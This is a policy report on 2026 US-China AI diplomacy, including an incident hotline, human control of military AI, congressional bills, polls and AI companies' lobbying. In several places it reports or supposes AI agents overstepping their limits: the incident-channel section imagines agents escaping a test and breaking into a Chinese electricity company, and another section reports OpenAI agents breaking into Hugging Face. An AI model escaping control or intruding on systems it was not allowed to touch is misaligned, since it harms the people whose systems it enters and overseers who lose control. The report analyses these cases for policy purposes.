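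Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society, so the American account came mainly from Treasury Secretary Bessent's interviews. He spoke of a "protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", but didn't say what it would contain. He also said he didn't think there would be any talks if China were ahead, and that the United States would put in its own practices and values and "roll those out to the world", as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. China is unlikely to see the dialogue as a way to adopt American rules.

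### Washington, September 2026

Expectations for the next round were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the analyst Paul Triolo, who thought officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. According to the Center for American Progress, Washington suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. In a post that many observers took as a list of Beijing's conditions, China's state broadcaster asked the Americans to separate real security threats from competition and to prove that any rules would bind American companies too.

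Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit. According to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, American officials announced the plan before the presidents met, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own list of results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

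| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions match in substance. The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used only "AI". Both lists were official, though neither created a treaty obligation. Berkowitz observes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel and what notice each side would give.

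### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the two sides would exchange best practices at their next meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He was stating American intentions for an exchange that had not yet taken place, and he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

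Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The White House did not respond to the Epoch Times' request for comment (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's remark fits Bessent's account but is broader and doesn't mention the armed forces.

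Bessent described the understanding both as requiring people to take part in "any" military decision that AI makes and as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither description specifies what a person has to do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may have no time to question it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

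The presidents discussed AI, but the reports on Shenzhen by VOA, Frudd and KJZZ mention no session in which officials compared testing methods, so whether the promised November exchange took place depends on what counts as one. None of the three reports that the incident channel has opened. Bessent described it on 10 November as still under construction, so it was probably not working by the end of the month.

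Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer still, because he announced them without a date for negotiations. The next opportunity to discuss them is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Reuters expected the two presidents to hold their fourth meeting of the year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit records the countries' promise to support each other as hosts of the Miami and Shenzhen summits. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for that meeting. If so, the presidents may have time to discuss the guardrails, though their officials would have to draft them first.

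### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. The American company has to notice and tell its government. An American official then calls a Chinese counterpart, explains which systems the agents have entered and how to shut them out, and says that nobody ordered the intrusion. The Chinese official passes the technical details to the people who can remove the agents and tells China's leaders that the intrusion may have been an accident. China can check some of this by looking for the agents where the Americans said they would be. Confirming that the intrusion was unintended would be harder, since a government could use the same story to cover a deliberate attack.

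The governments first have to decide which events call for a warning. The GCSP commentary proposes a list that includes the theft of a model's weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous AI, the failure of biological safeguards and a serious loss of control. Under its proposal, companies would have about 72 hours to report these events. That may be soon enough for an investigation, but a government whose power grid is failing would want to know within hours.

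Bessent's version appears to be narrower. Each country would notify the other of serious incidents connected with its own models, according to the official text of his speech as cited by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). This makes it fairly clear which country should notify the other when a company loses control of its system, but much less clear when criminals in a third country have altered a Chinese open-weight model or thieves have stolen an American one.

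Even under clear rules, officials might withhold a warning because the details could reveal an unreleased model's abilities or a secret military project. A company that fears lawsuits might also delay telling its own government. If officials do call, the other side might not answer. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks, but the line between Washington and Beijing has a worse record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. A separate military line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and neither line has staff who specialise in AI.

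In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings on a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. Officials who already know each other and have agreed on terminology would be more likely to understand a warning. A Chinese expert quoted by AI Safety in China recommends that the two countries also rehearse scenarios, together or in parallel. This preparation can't force Beijing to answer during a political crisis. It should help more with accidents that happen when relations are normal, which could themselves start a crisis.

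### Expertise without authority

The Asia Society paper, written before the September summit, argues that mistrust is only part of the difficulty. In both governments, the people who know how to test frontier models are usually not the ones with the power to make decisions, a problem the paper calls the "expertise-authority gap".

On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models, but it cannot license or block them, and companies work with it voluntarily. Its position is also insecure. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The NSA has more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for early talks with China. Bessent has Trump's confidence and leads the negotiations, but his staff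 is small and the Treasury has little background in AI.

China's foreign ministry can negotiate general principles, but it cannot give orders to the security services, the armed forces or the economic planners. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments from companies that build large language models, but it mainly aims to control information. CnAISDA, a network of research institutes, has much of the technical knowledge. It doesn't test models itself, although several of its members do. The paper names Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, as someone who could connect the experts with the leadership.

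In the electricity example, this gap could mean that an American diplomat reaches a Chinese diplomat within minutes, but neither knows whether the agents are still spreading or who can order a shutdown. Clayton's task force may help the American side coordinate, but it can only advise. Staff turnover also continues. Trump recently replaced the White House's cyber director, whose office the paper describes as competing to lead on frontier AI.

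The Asia Society expects the two governments to build a flexible set of arrangements rather than a single treaty, with experts comparing tests and senior officials supervising them. It expects this to take at least one or two years.

### The Center for American Progress proposals

The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to go further and address the pace of AI development. It suggested that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and then ask directly whether China would discuss slowing development. It also proposed five results for the two governments to aim for.

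| Proposal | Outcome by late November |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Announced in September, probably not yet working |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | None in the September passages on AI |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with a November date, on "risks and benefits" |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None in the September passages on AI |
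| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate national texts; no mention of loss of control in the passages on AI |

The governments thus accepted the proposals that required them to give up the least. They have not defined a serious threat, so they have not agreed on when they would even discuss slowing down.

The proposal on research could work without China's agreement. The center argues that even if only Americans published their methods for controlling AI, Chinese developers might build those methods into their own open-weight models. This is plausible, but some of what American companies published could also make Chinese models more powerful.

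### Criticism from both directions

People who want limits say these talks change little. KJZZ observes that Trump's trip to Asia produced mostly agreements to keep talking. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the talks to aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. The Center for American Progress thinks that after the summer's incidents, it is not enough to let companies police themselves.

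MacCarthy and Schonander reply that negotiating red lines and release restrictions now would be asking too much, but that both may come later, once the two sides have restored a minimum of trust. The GCSP commentary adds that cooperation on aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical measures. This history supports starting small, but it doesn't show that small steps will lead to limits in time, and the Asia Society estimates that even the modest arrangements could take until 2028. An incident channel could prevent a war over an accident, so it is worth having even if no limits ever follow, but it would do little against a superintelligent system that had already escaped control.

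Others worry that the talks give China too much. A dialogue between the two governments treats China as America's equal in AI, and Chinese officials could use technical meetings to learn what American models can do. Chinese researchers already argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, and the Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology.

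Supporters would keep such demands off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude access to American models and chip controls from the talks, and McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, still favours cooperation on safety. So far, Washington seems able to keep the subjects separate, since the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The worry about information is harder to answer for cyberattacks, because a useful warning might have to describe the weakness that an American model had found.

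## Where the parties, Congress and voters stand

When the Trump administration announced AI talks with China in May 2026, Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?* quoted a senator from each party. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, defended the talks because he wanted a dialogue that would lead to "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was "very wary" because he didn't think China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property. Each party is divided over deals with China and over rules at home, but party still matters. All 17 senators who asked Trump in September to consider a mutual pause with China were Democrats.

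### The Democrats

Those senators sent their letter on 23 September, the day before Xi's White House visit. The group, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use frontier models. The agreement would cover testing standards, model monitoring, human control over autonomous systems and technical means of verification, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

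Accounts differ on how firmly the letter asked for a slowdown. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) says the senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. enikos.gr's *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι*, a Greek account of a Politico story, quotes them as seeking an agreement that would slow the most advanced systems and possibly pause them. If the translation is accurate, the senators asked for a slowdown and treated only the pause as optional.

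The senators did not want American safeguards to wait for a deal. They cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can check on each other. The signatories were a little over a third of the Senate's 47 Democrats and allied independents, so the letter is not the party's position. In a House letter of 18 September, members including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera of California called for sustained dialogue with China on AI safety.

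Senator Sanders and his allies want to go further. When Amodei published his November essay, Representative Casar replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and again called for a ban, Common Dreams reported. After the midterms, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona demanded a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold would affect companies well beyond the leading ones.

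Other Democrats put competition with China first. Chuck Schumer of New York, the party's Senate leader, pressed Trump in September to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. Van Hollen instead called for rules for both countries. The two positions are compatible, and Amodei supports both chip limits and a safety agreement. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leadership contests depend on many issues besides AI, so the result doesn't show what Senate Democrats thought of the letter.

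Mark Warner of Virginia, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants international rules, though he calls the fear of extinction "over the top". He worries that swarms of AI agents could take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* reports that he wants the United States to work with China, France and the United Arab Emirates against people who would misuse AI.

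Several likely candidates for president in 2028 have focused on domestic regulation. Representative Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley proposes a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026).

### The Republicans

Republican leaders in the House have mostly followed Trump. Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium and repeated David Sacks's argument that companies can slow themselves down, as Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis*. Johnson said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against writing rules for something Congress does not yet understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet first.

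Some prominent conservative Republicans want binding rules. Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk", and in mid-September he and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that Amodei's first essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Celeste Maloy of Utah has joined Jacobs and another Democrat, Don Beyer of Virginia, on a safety bill that she says would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

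The split became public on 16 September, when John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to install a "kill switch" that they would control themselves. Rand Paul of Kentucky, a fellow Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's example is a better argument for redrafting the bill than for waiting, because a compute threshold could exclude most medical software.

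Conservative support for a treaty is weaker. Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which commits him to a ban but not to any particular treaty. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, urged Trump to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi. Of the Republican officeholders named here, Lankford has come closest to asking for an agreement.

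| Figure | Proposal or position | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump (R) | No global regulation; "joint guardrails" with Xi | 19–20 November 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News; KJZZ |
| Speaker Mike Johnson (R) | A summit with AI companies; no emergency moratorium | 13 September 2026 | Basu |
| Sen. Rand Paul (R) | Study before regulation | 16 September 2026 | Anews |
| Sen. John Kennedy (R) | Mandatory kill switch | 16 September 2026 | Anews |
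| Sen. Josh Hawley (R) | A vote on his bill with Blumenthal | 15 September 2026 | Solender |
| Rep. Celeste Maloy (R) | Federal safety requirements and outside checks | 19 November 2026 | Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |
| Sen. James Lankford (R) | Dialogue with China towards an agreement | May 2026 | Semafor |
| Steve Bannon | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence |
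| Sen. Chris Van Hollen (D) | Formal agreement with China; mutual pause to be considered | 23 September 2026 | IANS |
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (I), Rep. Greg Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | 23 September 2026 | Landes |
| Sen. Chuck Schumer (D) | Tighter chip restrictions on China | September 2026 | IANS |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Wary of AI talks with China | May 2026 | Semafor |
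| Sen. Mark Warner (D) | Safety standards by year-end; international cooperation | 16 September 2026 | The Straits Times |

### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no safety law for frontier AI by early December. In September the most promising bill was a narrow one from Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune. It would have made companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce it within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress.

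Warner had thought the bill relied too heavily on reporting incidents after they happened. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). On 29 September a single Republican objection stopped his attempt to pass mandatory reviews. Warner promised to keep trying, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Because one senator was enough to block each bill, neither his defeat nor Kennedy's shows how many senators would have voted for them.

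Three broader bills have since taken shape. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as of 4 December.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
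| Main power | Binding safety standards; Commerce Department can block a model | Licence required before release | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding standards |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and the first bill to address pacing directly. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully involved in research, so CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. If the American government agreed on a limit with China, it would need some such power over its own companies, though the bill itself would bind only Americans. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as the bill became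 law, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Ending a filibuster takes 60 Senate votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks they could probably get four, and names Hawley, Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republicans who have led the push for action. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Basu wrote before the election that the gap between the parties would probably prevent consensus until early 2029. Trump's later openness to "reasonable" rules makes that forecast a little less likely to hold.

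The parties have agreed more readily about China. Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to succeed him as speaker, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has formed with more than two dozen House members. A select committee on AI is less certain, because some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

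### State laws and preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have also passed AI safety laws. Technology companies and the White House have tried to preempt, or override, such laws with a single federal standard.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state laws in court and cutting off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency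 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts to override these laws over the past year has been a statute.

The White House has also pressured Republicans in the states. In February it told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a safety bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and the bill failed. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

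In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's revision of 19 November, which Obernolte has not signed on to, replaces this with a federal "floor" that lets states set stricter rules but not more lenient ones.

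Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. He cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but also restrict the information they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

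Schruers's objection is weaker for frontier safety than for online services. The leading developers are large, and a company can often satisfy several states by following the strictest state's law. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders in September for binding federal standards that left states free to go further, according to ARI (2026). Federal minimum standards would also suit an international agreement on minimum testing standards, because a stricter law in California would not break an American promise to other countries.

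### What the polls measure

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was moving too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In another September poll, half thought AI was moving too fast, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). That poll surveyed voters rather than all adults, which may explain part of the gap, as may differences in question wording or answer options.

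*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, includes its exact questions and results by party. Its margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

| Question | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | Safety | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
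| | Innovation | 12% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy?" | Approve | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| | Disapprove | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |

Republican and Democratic voters differ much less over AI safety than over Trump. About 42 percent of Republican voters were not sure what they thought of his AI policy, though almost none were unsure about his performance as president. Many may therefore have no firm view of that policy, for or against.

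The first question doesn't mention any tradeoff, so choosing safety appears to have no downside. Wiblin cites a poll by an unnamed pollster in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. So safety rules can have broad support even when the question mentions a downside. But the word "keep" may have raised support, since it suggests that the rules already exist and that the alternative is to abolish them.

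None of these results measures support for a treaty, and none of the questions quoted here mentions China. A voter might want safety rules, welcome a deal that slowed both countries, and still refuse to slow down if China did not, so pollsters would have to ask about each separately. Polls from advocacy groups also need care. One Hart Research poll covered only likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, and a group that campaigns for AI regulation presented the results at its own event. Of the 3,011 respondents, 88 percent wanted a candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 76 percent wanted states to keep their power to regulate.

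### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress and gained six governorships in the midterms on 3 November. AI mattered mostly through data centres, which many communities blame for higher electricity bills, noise and heavy water use. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which big majorities opposed building a data centre nearby.

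Most local measures against data centres passed, though counts vary. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 40 of 41 passed, while Landes cites a tally in which about 33 restrictive measures passed, out of roughly 45 on data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most ballots had no such measure, but that Democrats who opposed data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

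This is good evidence that voters will punish politicians over the local effects of AI, but weaker evidence that they will do so over AI safety. The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 adults in August about data centres in their communities, and 65 percent opposed them, as did 52 percent of Republicans. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but that doesn't prove data centres changed their votes. Someone can also vote against a local data centre and still want America to build it elsewhere and stay ahead of China.

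### Legal routes into an agreement

The new Congress cannot make an agreement with China by itself, because the Constitution leaves negotiation to the president. But it can pass domestic rules, refuse its consent or urge him to negotiate. A president who wants an agreement has four main routes.

| Route | Approval needed | Agreements it suits | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
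| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | A lasting ban or limit | By giving notice under its terms, usually without a Senate vote |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | A limit, or testing standards that need new law | By giving notice, though the domestic law remains |
| Executive agreement | The president, within powers he already has | An incident channel or exchanges between testing institutes | By giving notice |
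| Non-binding commitment | None | Shared science and statements of principle | At any time |

If all 100 senators voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus in the new Senate. Having both houses approve an agreement instead would be easier, although a filibuster would normally raise the Senate requirement to 60. Both routes were used for arms control in 1972, when the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by a two-thirds vote and both houses approved a companion agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers.

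The president needs much less help from Congress to set up a warning system. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum that never went to the Senate. But to enforce a limit on AI, officials would need legal authority to stop private companies from training models. If the limit also restricted weapons in a militarily significant way, American law would require either a treaty or an act of Congress.

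A treaty is harder to join than to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether a president needs the Senate's consent to withdraw. In 2023 Congress tried to make leaving NATO harder by forbidding a president to withdraw without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on that law. An agreement made by the president alone is even easier to reverse. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

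Domestic law is harder for a president to undo than an international agreement. If Congress wrote a speed limit on AI development into a statute as part of a deal with China, a later president could abandon the deal, but American companies would remain bound until Congress changed the law, though the president could enforce it weakly. Lawmakers who feared that American companies would be bound while China was free could make the limit expire if the agreement ended, but then any future president could end both.

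## Where the AI companies stand, and what they stand to gain

Any frontier AI law that Congress passes would bind companies that are already lobbying over its wording. The heads of four of them have publicly supported slower development, but OpenAI's president and Meta have put large sums into election campaigns against strict rules.

### The companies' positions

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's plan soon after his first essay on pacing, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

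| Company | Mandatory testing | Coordinated slowdown | Agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (Amodei, June and 30 November) | Yes (Amodei, 12 September and 30 November) | Yes, with export controls (Amodei, 12 September and 30 November) |
| OpenAI | Wants mandatory national safety rules (policy essay, 9 September) | Yes (Altman, September; company statement, 30 November) | Part of the plan Altman backed in September |
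| Google | Hassabis backs a testing body, according to Sacks (August) | Yes (Hassabis, September) | Would pause if other countries and companies did (Hassabis, January) |
| xAI | Accepts voluntary outside assessment (White House Accord, 29 September) | Yes (Musk, September) | Part of the plan Musk backed in September |

A company commits itself to very little by agreeing with an essay. Common Dreams considers the limits Amodei proposed more explicit than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. But Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a newsletter article hostile to regulation, reports that OpenAI endorsed four California bills in a 9 September essay by its policy chief, Chris Lehane.

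Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. Google's releases are consistent with Hassabis's January offer to pause only if others did.

Anthropic and OpenAI also differ over chip export controls. Amodei wants to tighten them, whereas OpenAI has stopped supporting them, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. On China, Altman has tried flattering Trump. After Trump rejected a slowdown in September, Altman remarked that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto takes the remark as an indirect reply.

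Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord and Microsoft did not, but signing doesn't show that a company would accept mandatory tests, let alone a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since testified before Congress. He mostly said he did not know or recall, according to reports summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

Some employees are more alarmed than their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science and did not resign, put the chance above 10 percent. Malone News reports that he acknowledged Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely.

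Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) answers that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, and that groups funded through an Anthropic investor's donations were the first to spread his post. These are reasons to be careful about the publicity, but they don't weaken the estimate from Hubinger, a senior researcher who was criticising his own employer's readiness.

### Election money

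Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, announced more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The committee wants one national framework in place of separate state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

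Brockman also co-wrote OpenAI's November statement on limiting superintelligence. A person can favour federal limits and oppose state laws, but a campaign to defeat politicians who write safety laws makes a federal safety law less likely.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want AI safeguards and chip export controls. The group opposes federal preemption unless Congress passes stronger protections.

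Meta put $65 million into politics and then quietly took back $25 million, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Mowshowitz describes the $65 million as meant to oppose regulation. The remaining $40 million is twice what Anthropic gave in February.

These are announced or reported sums, and the final totals in Federal Election Commission filings may differ. Chow found that the committees favouring faster development struggled to turn their money into victories.

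Anthropic has also stepped up its lobbying, spending more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Some of its lobbying is ordinary business, including at least $90,000 spent in California over the past year to promote policies that favour data centres.

### The charge of regulatory capture

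Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Anthropic's critics start with the fixed costs of compliance, which burden small companies more than large ones. If audits and the staff to handle them cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, and one with $20 million would spend half. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceding in 2018 that a company as large as his "inherently just has the resources" to comply with more rules.

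Open-weight developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it, so a law that required either would be hardest on them. A slowdown could protect the leading company by giving its rivals less chance to overtake it.

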